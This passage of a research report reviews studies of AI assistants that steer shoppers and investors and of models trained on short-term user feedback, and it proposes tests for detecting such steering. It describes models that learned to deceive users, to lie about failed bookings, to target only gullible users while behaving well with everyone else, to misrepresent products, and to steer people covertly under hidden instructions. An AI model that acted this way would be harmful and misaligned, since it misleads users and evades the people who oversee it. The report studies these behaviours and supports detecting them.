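| Satisfaction right after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no sign that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The company would not have to wait months for better information, because a language model simulated the outcomes on which the later ratings in training were based.

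The participants followed assigned requirements, read prepared replies and did not spend their own money, so the regret rates may not carry over to real shops. The chatbots also harmed participants by making false claims about products, which a perfectly patient shopper would have believed too. The experiment therefore supports the argument about short windows but does not show that a model learned to exploit impatience.

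### Simulated users who reward bad advice

An earlier experiment came closer to present bias. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful action far more often.

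Here the pleasure came within the reward window and the harm came after it, as in the β model. But the researchers built the pleasant experience into the simulation, and they describe this setting as unrealistic. They also didn't give the simulated users a β, so they could not check whether the assistant succeeded mainly with present-biased users.

In another setting, the model handled travel bookings that failed because of a technical error users couldn't see. It learned to claim that the bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. This is deception, and it would work on users with or without present bias.

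Most worryingly, when only 2 percent of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Conversations may therefore reveal more about users than the browsing records in the newspaper experiment did, although the study's descriptions were unusually plain, presenting some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found the same result even when they did not tell the model that these users were gullible.

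### Training models to win sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for beating a competitor. They had two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches for 1,024 Amazon electronics products. Twenty simulated customers compared pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the customers' reasons. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 other products and used GPT-4o to look for claims that misrepresented the product.

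| | Win rate against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, and it depends on one of three rounds of checking. In the other two, the rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training.

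The evidence for Llama is stronger with a second set of simulated customers. Misrepresentation rose in every round, from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and the win rate reached 57.1 percent. People to whom El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions also preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Rewarding sales seems likely to make models somewhat less truthful, but the effect in this study is small and uneven. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training against the original customers but hardly sold more.

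Bargaining experiments support the same conclusion. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to maximize its profit in simulated haggling over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The model got better deals but became less honest. When the researchers trained a buyer and a seller together, the seller gained an advantage and the two sides' combined gains fell. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that a seller model with 30 billion parameters, rewarded for profit during training, extracted more from buyers than general-purpose models with over a trillion. It learned to work out what different buyers would pay and to match products to the buyers who valued them most.

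A deployer may therefore not need an especially powerful model to sell aggressively. But none of these experiments varied when the buyer would receive or enjoy the product. The models learned to persuade, mislead and bargain, tactics that also work on people without present bias.

### Chatbots tuned on real users' reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training on the public. Users can mark a reply from the company's chatbot with a heart, though they do so for only about 0.1 percent of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then added its prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user messages.

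Giving heart reactions a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent, to about 0.128 percent of replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began ending conversations too early, because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent.

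This was the opposite of keeping people talking, which shows that a deployer may predict the effects of its own reward poorly. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week. They note that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model. Companies therefore have both a technical and a commercial reason to use short reward windows.

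Reports about OpenAI also describe training on quick preferences. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a reader's notes on a Wall Street Journal article, quotes the newspaper as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on which of two replies ChatGPT users preferred. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a New York Times investigation found that the company had optimized ChatGPT to increase interaction. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* cites the Times as reporting that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A growth target affects which model a company releases, even though it is not a training reward.

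### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged "impulsive actions".

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

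Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It had approved the model using the same kind of evidence it had used to train it, so that evidence was almost bound to look favourable.

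By April 27, OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A prompt can therefore offset some of the effects of training, at least for a while.

This is the clearest public case of a company unintentionally producing advice to act impulsively. OpenAI published no figures on purchases or on how often the model urged people to act impulsively, so the case doesn't show that the model exploited present bias in shopping. OpenAI was both provider and deployer. If a shop used another company's model with the same fault, its assistant could encourage impulse purchases without anyone at the shop having asked it to.

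### Making a model's advice less patient

The study closest to present bias changed a model's advice by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces when processing text, rather than by prompting or further training. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) compared the activations for short-term and long-term answers to the same questions. They then added the difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions.

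The new questions asked whether a user should take one sum of money now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. On average, the unmodified model recommended waiting if the later sum was at least 2.67 times the immediate one. This threshold rose to 8.34 times when the researchers pushed the model strongly toward short-term answers and fell to 1.12 times when they pushed it toward long-term answers. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

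A company that can modify a model's internals could therefore make the model's financial advice much less patient without writing any instruction that would reveal the change. Mráz and Shenk warn that a malicious actor could abuse this. Prompts can also change how patient some models are. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future.

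But less patient advice isn't necessarily present-biased. Most of the change in Mráz and Shenk's experiment came at long delays, which looks more like a general loss of patience (a lower δ) than a lower β. A lower β would matter just as much at short delays. Every question included an immediate payment, so the researchers couldn't test whether the advice reversed when both payments lay in the future. The experiment also didn't involve any people who might have followed the advice.

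As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained an assistant to exploit present bias measured in its users. Such a study would have to show that the assistant sells more to people with a low β, and that this difference disappears when everything in the offer happens a month later.

### What stands in a deployer's way

Pushing a model toward one goal can make it worse at others. In Meta's experiment, the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the smaller weight on hearts and 16 percent with the larger. Mráz and Shenk's model became worse at planning trips when they made it favour short-term answers. A deployer whose users come for competent help could lose more from such changes than it gains in quick sales.

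Safety training offers limited protection. Williams and colleagues used a Llama model that had already been through safety training, yet it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training on user approval. Adding safety examples did little to reduce this behaviour, even when they made up to 75 percent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, however, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but left it discouraging people from travelling, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the trained models.

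These were small models from 2024, and newer ones may resist more. But Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger Gemma models with up to 27 billion weights, so size alone didn't prevent it.

Model providers can also refuse to carry out the training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI rejected their election material. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products. A deployer can avoid a provider's checks by downloading an open model and training it on its own computers.

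## What steered conversations do to people's choices

A deployer gains from steering an assistant only if people follow its advice. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether they do by having people shop, invest or seek advice with chatbots that had hidden instructions. The chatbots changed many choices, and many participants didn't notice the steering. But almost all of these experiments measure steering toward a particular product, which works on patient people too. Only one group of experiments concerns impatience, and its chatbots were not set up to influence anyone.

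### Changing which product people choose

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 528 people in Britain had ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the assistant to favour one novel subtly and without lying, and they varied which one. Participants then said which book they would buy, though nobody bought anything. The researchers estimate that 36 percent would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it.

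That figure compares two opposite instructions. A neutral assistant would presumably have produced a result in between, so the effect of steering compared with no steering was smaller. The books were also similar in genre, price and rating, so participants had little reason to resist.

Two years later, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested newer models with a much larger choice of books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software marked a random fifth of the books it showed each person as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

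Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, or a version of Qwen or DeepSeek. In the neutral version, the model also showed sponsored books first but gave every book its original description. In the other three versions, the system prompt instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another added an instruction for the model to hide what it was doing.

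| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

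Replacing the search page with a neutral chat made no significant difference, so the persuasion came from the instruction, not the conversational format. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models varied widely in how often they followed a mild request to favour sponsors. In this experiment, the instruction was explicit, and the five models did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

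The models promoted sponsored books partly by making the others sound dull. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also added caveats to unsponsored books far more often, and described more of them in flat, minimal language. The caveats and flat descriptions were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't control when the models used them. The models rarely made demonstrably false claims in favour of a book.

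The experiment is strong evidence of covert steering, but it doesn't show that the models appealed to impatience. The researchers' list of eleven sales tactics has no category for deadlines or for enjoying a book sooner.

### Spending more and choosing worse

Salvi and colleagues' participants could not overspend, because they did not pay for the book. Zac and Gal (2025) studied spending directly in *The price of advice*. According to their summary for the publication ProMarket, they gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

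People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the steering version, averaging more than €1, or about 7 percent of the budget. The clothes they bought did not have better Amazon ratings. But ratings are a rough measure of quality and would not show whether a more expensive shirt lasted longer.

Even the unmodified chatbots raised spending, so a deployer can get part of this effect without writing any instructions. Zac and Gal attribute the increase partly to the products the chatbots mentioned. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the chatbots drew attention to well-known brands, which often cost more.

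Participants could keep the money they didn't spend, so this experiment resembles a decision about whether to spend now more than the book studies do. But the steering chatbot did not necessarily appeal to impatience. It told one participant who wanted a black T-shirt that a better one "might save you in the long run". That argument, to spend more today to have more later, should appeal most to patient people.

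Harm from advice is easier to show when one option is worse whatever happens. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed an investment task with such an option. Each investor decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to put into an index fund in each of six rounds, then chose between two funds that followed the same index. The researchers later converted the final balance into pounds.

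One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value. The other charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent of the final value. If x is the amount set aside in each round, c the purchase charge and f the final fee, the payout is proportional to:

(x − c)(1 − f)

Someone who sets aside 100 units gets 89.2 (98 × 0.91) times the index return from the first fund and 91.2 (94 × 0.97) times the same return from the second, so the second is better however the index performs. The first is better for anyone who sets aside 66 units or fewer.

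Some investors chose between two funds without advice, and others consulted GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser, human or AI, to promote one of the funds, and paid the human advisers a commission if the investor chose it. In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to the investor's bank. The table shows how many investors chose the fund that was better for them.

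| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The chatbot could therefore help as much as it could harm, depending on an instruction that investors couldn't see. It was significantly more persuasive than laypeople, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. Only 200 investors consulted professionals, and the difference between professionals and the chatbot was not statistically significant when both promoted the worse fund.

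Steering also affected investors who could manage on their own. Among those who set aside at least 67 units, 87.7 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48 percent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Investors most often sent only one message, so this influence doesn't require a long conversation.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 people who made hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were more than the person needed, or encouraged dependence. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot.

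In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases when the chatbot had a hidden goal, and in 59.6 percent when it also had a list of psychological tactics. With a neutral chatbot, the figure was 28.3 percent according to the paper's results and 35.8 percent according to its abstract. The gap is large either way. The tactics did not increase switching, so a deployer may only need to give the chatbot a goal.

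The chatbot could use urgency as a tactic, but it did so in only 3 percent of its replies about purchases. It used flattering or pleasant language, distraction and justification much more often. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether the urgent replies were more effective than the others.

### How many people noticed

The share of people who notice steering depends greatly on what researchers tell them and how they ask.

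| Experiment | What participants knew | Noticed steering |
|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | The assistant served a seller who preferred some books | 61% |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chat | No warning | 22% |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden intent | No warning | 15% |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases, hidden aim only | No warning or direct question | 13% |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases, hidden aim and tactics | No warning or direct question | 29% |

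Werner and colleagues asked participants directly whether the assistant had tried to influence them and offered a bonus for correct answers, so their figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Some participants may also have guessed. The figures from Sabour and colleagues may be too low, because suspicious participants had no particular reason to mention their suspicion.

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most people didn't suspect that anything was wrong. Those who did suspect the persuasive chat were right about the products 80 percent of the time. This suggests that prompting people to look for steering might help them more than training them to recognize particular tactics.

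In Werner and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had a significant effect even on people who correctly said it was steering them. The effect seemed stronger among those who noticed nothing, though the evidence for that difference was weak. Even if the difference is real, it is unclear whether noticing the steering weakened its effect, since someone who dislikes the recommended book has more reason to wonder why the assistant keeps praising it.

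People can prefer an assistant that advertises to them. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a normal chatbot, one with undisclosed advertisements, or one with labelled advertisements. The advertising chatbots might, for example, suggest a particular calorie-tracking app to someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan. The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks, but many users preferred its replies and found them friendlier and more helpful.

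Many of Tang and Shin's participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions. Self-reports are weaker evidence than recorded choices, but these are consistent with Sabour and colleagues' finding that most people considered the manipulative chatbots helpful. A deployer that judged its assistant by user ratings could easily miss the harm, as in the experiment with chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

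### Whether disclosure protects people

Salvi and colleagues found that disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book, though they had predicted it would. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books throughout. In that group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without the warning and labels.

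Labels may still weaken the persuasion. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range for the labels' effect from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1 point. The unlabelled persuasive chat exceeded the neutral one by 34 points, so labels might have removed a little over a third of that gap, or none of it. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so some of the difference between the two versions could come from who took part.

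Greubel and colleagues found even less benefit from disclosure. They told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investors chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2 percent of these investors chose the better one, almost the same as the 34.4 percent with the neutral presentation. The standard error is 4 points, so the disclosure could have prevented at most about 9 points of the 29-point harm.

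Their disclosure, however, did not tell investors which fund would earn the bonus, so even a suspicious investor could not tell which way to correct the advice. Salvi and colleagues' labels identified the promoted products but still had little effect. The two experiments therefore cover different weaknesses in disclosure, which makes their agreement more convincing.

Other evidence also suggests that disclosure may not protect users. Half of the participants who received labelled advertisements from Tang and Shin's chatbot said they had not noticed any advertising language, and a label can't help people who don't notice it. Werner and colleagues told all participants in advance that the assistant acted for a seller with its own preferences, and the steering still worked.

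Salvi and colleagues suggest that a "Sponsored" label gives people information about a product but doesn't expose the chatbot's argument for it. Someone who sees the label beside one book may still believe the chatbot's warning that another is slow. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which made the disclosure another reason to buy. The researchers also found that labels did not change how the models described the books, so people still had to judge the same one-sided advice.

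A disclosure attached to the argument itself might work better, though none of these experiments tested one. For example, the assistant could say that it described the sponsored book at greater length because the publisher paid, and then describe the alternatives equally well. The experiments give legislators who introduce disclosure duties little reason to expect that a label alone will let buyers defend themselves.

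Telling the models to hide their intentions reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points, much more than the labels did, because the models then described the alternatives more fairly. A deployer that cares only about sales in a single session would therefore do better to label its sponsors and promote their products openly. Concealment makes commercial sense if the deployer fears complaints, regulators or a later loss of trust.

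### Waiting for a chatbot's answer

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* that people make less patient choices when an AI agent helps them than when a person does. The researchers think people associate AI with fast processing, which makes delays feel longer.

In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from a chatbot or a human specialist. While they waited, they chose between a rebate of $30 immediately and $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot were significantly more likely to take the $30, and said the four weeks felt further away.

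The follow-up experiments support the speed explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the AI as deliberately slow and thorough. It also disappeared when the advice arrived immediately, and when the researchers gave a calendar date such as "October 17" instead of a delay of "one month".

These results suggest that a deployer could influence users' patience without putting any argument in the chatbot's replies. It could show an offer while the user waits, and describe a later benefit as "a month away" instead of giving the date. The results also suggest that showing dates is a simple protection. But the participants responded to imaginary situations, and the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts after the answer arrives.

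A delay that merely feels longer changes choices through ordinary discounting, the δ in the model, so the effect is probably not present bias in the sense of β. Suppose a person has a β of 0.8 and no other discounting. They value the later $35 at 0.8 × 35 = $28 and take the $30. If four weeks come to feel like five, they still value the $35 at $28, because β applies only once, however long the delay.

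Another test would be to offer people a choice between $30 in four weeks and $35 in eight. Waiting for a chatbot should affect this choice if it makes people less patient in general, but not if it affects only their desire for immediate rewards. None of the experiments that Petrova describes made this comparison. They also used choices about money, which are a poor guide to how people weigh immediate enjoyment.

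The loan results are even further from what present bias predicts. People who received car loan options from an AI preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, apparently because a long series of payments felt even longer. Someone with strong present bias would tend to prefer lower payments now. A lender that wanted to profit from slow repayment would gain nothing from this preference for shorter loans.

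Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 2022. Customers of LendingTree, which uses an algorithm to select loan offers, took shorter loans than the industry average. LendingTree's customers may be people who want to finish paying sooner. The researchers adjusted for credit scores but acknowledge that they can't prove the cause from this data.

### Regret, reversed choices and β

None of these experiments estimated participants' β or compared the same steered offer now and at a later date, so they can't show whether a chatbot had more influence on present-biased people. Some recorded changes of mind, but these need careful interpretation.

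Salvi and colleagues came closest to measuring regret. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the drop was not significant.

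Only about 35 percent had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it in the persuasive versions changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Salvi and colleagues interpret it as a reaction against manipulation. That is a plausible reason to give up a book, but it has nothing to do with when people would enjoy it. People also made the second decision minutes after the first, whereas present bias predicts regret later, when the drawbacks of a choice arrive.

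Sabour and colleagues recorded preferences before and after the conversation, so they could see people abandon an option they had originally rated highest. Both ratings concerned the same imaginary choice and were made only minutes apart. Although the change resembles someone breaking a plan, the chatbot's arguments explain it without present bias.

In the same study, unemployed participants seemed more likely than full-time workers to move toward harmful purchases. The result was not significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it deserves a follow-up study. Sabour and colleagues suggest that financial strain may lead people to choose options with low initial costs, such as subscriptions. Even if the association holds, people who are short of cash may prefer a low first payment without being present-biased.

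The funds in Greubel and colleagues' experiment also differed in when they charged fees. The fund with the lower purchase charge charged more at the end, like a contract designed for present-biased customers. But all six rounds passed within a few minutes and investors received one final payment, so present bias could not affect the choice. Without advice, most people chose the fund with the higher purchase charge, even when it was worse for them. They may have just looked for the lower percentage fee.

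Even a reversal between an earlier and a later choice would not prove present bias. Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross-Period Impatience*, argue that researchers have confused present bias with inconsistent time preferences in general. They found such inconsistency reliably only when they moved choices substantially into the future, for example by months. Present bias predicts a change as soon as the reward is no longer immediate, so it can't explain that pattern. They attribute the pattern to how people divide time into financial periods.

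This complicates the earlier test of moving a whole offer to next month. Someone might refuse the later offer because next month belongs to a different budget, not because the temptation has gone. Researchers should also move the offer by only a day or a week. If present bias is responsible, most of the change in people's choices should appear with that short delay.

Salvi and colleagues' method could be adapted to test whether persuasion works through present bias. After a neutral or a persuasive chat, participants could choose whether to buy an e-book delivered either today or in two weeks. Payment would always be due a month after delivery. If persuasion increased purchases more when the book was available today, that would be evidence that it worked partly through present bias. The researchers would also need to measure each person's β separately and check that the extra buyers had low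 values.

Such an experiment would have to be larger. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per group to detect an effect of roughly 10 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects would require about 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in total, because the uncertainty of both effects adds up. That is feasible, since Greubel and colleagues' final sample had 3,700 people.

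If a chatbot can persuade many people to choose a random book or a worse fund, as in these experiments, it could probably also persuade some to order a takeaway they had planned to avoid. No study has yet measured whether it would be especially effective with impatient people, or when the food could arrive within the hour.

### Small stakes, short sessions and paid participants

Around two-thirds of the people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment took $1 instead of their chosen book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People who used the persuasive chatbots kept their books as often as people in the other versions, which the researchers take as evidence of genuine conviction. But most people in every version preferred the dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they chose.

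The investment mistake cost even less. With the returns Greubel and colleagues used, someone who set aside 100 units per round and chose the worse fund lost about 22 units on average, or less than 6 pence. The largest average loss, for someone who set aside the minimum of 15, was less than 9 pence. The experiment shows that people followed bad advice about real money, but not that they would follow it with their savings.

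Higher stakes might make people more careful, or might make them rely more on an apparent expert. People also can't learn from costly mistakes over a single session, as experienced payday borrowers seem to have done over time. Repeated use could make people more sceptical of an assistant, but it could also build trust that a deployer later exploits.

Paid participants also have their own reasons to hurry. Salvi and colleagues paid $2 for a task that took about 11 minutes, so anyone who spent longer comparing books earned less per hour. That could lead more people to accept the chatbot's first suggestion, just as time pressure increased mistakes in the European Commission's experiment. But Greubel and colleagues excluded people who repeatedly failed questions about the instructions, so their investors may have understood the choice better than many bank customers would.

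Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random, whereas a real deployer could use months of conversations to promote whichever sponsor best suited each user. But the deployer's users could also leave the chat, read independent reviews or wait until the next day, while the researchers asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere.

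## How covert steering can be detected

In the experiments on shoppers and investors, the researchers wrote the hidden instructions themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone investigating a real company can often see only the assistant's replies. With more access, they might read other people's conversations, inspect the system prompt or the model, or follow what customers did after a purchase. Most available methods test for steering toward a particular product. To find out whether an assistant exploits impatience, the investigator also has to vary when the user gets the product.

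### Paired tests

In a paired test, the investigator sends two requests that differ in one feature and compares the answers. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, applied this idea to a simulated travel agency. One language model wrote messages recommending trips that would earn a commission, while a plain template gave only the facts of the same trips. Another model played the traveller and rated how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent each offer seemed, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into a decision. Across 143 pairs, the traveller accepted 56.6 percent of offers after the sales message and 49.0 percent after the plain one, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, but when Liu extended that test to 270 pairs, the difference was 3.0 points and significant.

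The effect would probably be smaller for the average offer, because Liu selected offers that the traveller was close to accepting or refusing. The test is also poor evidence about hurrying, since Liu's rule gave urgency the least weight of the four ratings. And Liu could swap the sales message for a neutral one, whereas an outsider testing a real assistant can change only the request, for example the user's budget, the date or the reason for buying.

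Assistants also give different answers to the same request, which an investigator who asks only once or twice could mistake for steering. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 shopping questions from real users to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries in search results), three times each. On average, two answers to the same question shared 18 percent of their combined products for ChatGPT, 29 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for AI Overviews. The true overlap is higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

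The researchers also compared the ChatGPT and Gemini websites with the companies' APIs, which software developers use to reach the models. Although each question went to the website and the API within a second of each other, the two shared on average only 12 percent of the sources they displayed for ChatGPT and 15 percent for Gemini. Sending thousands of questions is much easier through an API, but the answers may differ from those customers see.

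An investigator who states every preference in the first request could miss steering that works through the assistant's questions. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had an assistant ask a simulated user one question. A separate model that didn't know who the sponsor was then chose between two products. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out its rival's, the separate model chose the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often. A milder commercial instruction had no effect. The test covered only 40 cases, but it shows why checking the final recommendation for bias isn't enough. An assistant could exploit present bias in the same way by asking "Do you want to play tonight?" and never asking what the user is saving for.

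### A timing test for present bias

An investigator could adapt the earlier test for present bias, which moves the whole offer to next month, to test the assistant's advice. This is a proposal, not an established method. The investigator asks the assistant about the same decision in two separate conversations, once for today and once for a month from now. For example, the budgeting user described earlier, who has given up games until a debt is paid off, could ask whether to buy a €40 game anyway. In one version, they would pay and start playing tonight, and in the other, they would do both on the same date next month. If the assistant recommends buying more often in the first version, its advice shifts toward spending when the purchase is immediate.

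The request has to make clear that nothing else differs between the two dates, including the price, the debt and the user's income, and that the user must commit now in both versions. Otherwise the assistant could sensibly advise waiting to see whether the debt shrinks or the game gets cheaper.

The underlying model might also treat the two versions differently even without the deployer's influence, so the investigator should give both to a comparison assistant that uses the same model without the deployer's instructions or training. The figures below are made up.

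| Replies that recommend buying | Today | A month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison assistant | 10% | 10% |
| Assistant that always promotes the game | 15% | 15% |
| Assistant that exploits impatience | 15% | 10% |

An assistant that always promotes the game steers users toward a product, but the timing test would not detect this because the assistant's advice is the same for both dates. Investigators can also compare its advice about one month ahead with its advice about two months ahead. Present bias predicts no difference between these, so a difference would suggest that the assistant responds to dates in general.

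A positive result would show that the assistant gives present-biased advice, but not that users follow it or that the deployer intended it. The test would miss a deployer whose assistant gives the same advice for every date but offers it when the user is most tempted. To detect this timing, investigators would have to keep test accounts open for weeks and record when messages arrive.

### How many conversations a test needs

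Because answers vary at random, a test needs enough conversations to distinguish a real difference from chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each version of the request (each arm of the test) is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so an assistant with no real difference would fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, at 80 percent. To distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent, the investigator needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 conversations per arm. Distinguishing 10 percent from 30 percent takes about 60 per arm.

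Including a comparison assistant requires more conversations, because the investigator has to estimate the difference between two differences. Suppose the comparison assistant recommends buying 10 percent of the time on both dates, while the suspect assistant does so 15 percent of the time for today and 10 percent for next month. Each of the four combinations of assistant and date then needs about 1,250 conversations, or 5,000 in total. These should cover many products and kinds of user, because repeating one question would only show how the assistant answers that question.

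### Targeted users and recognizable tests

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each request to ChatGPT and Gemini from a new browser profile, without logging in. This kept earlier conversations from affecting the answers, but it also limits the results to users the assistants have no history with. A deployer could steer only the regular customers whose habits it knows, and this test would miss it.

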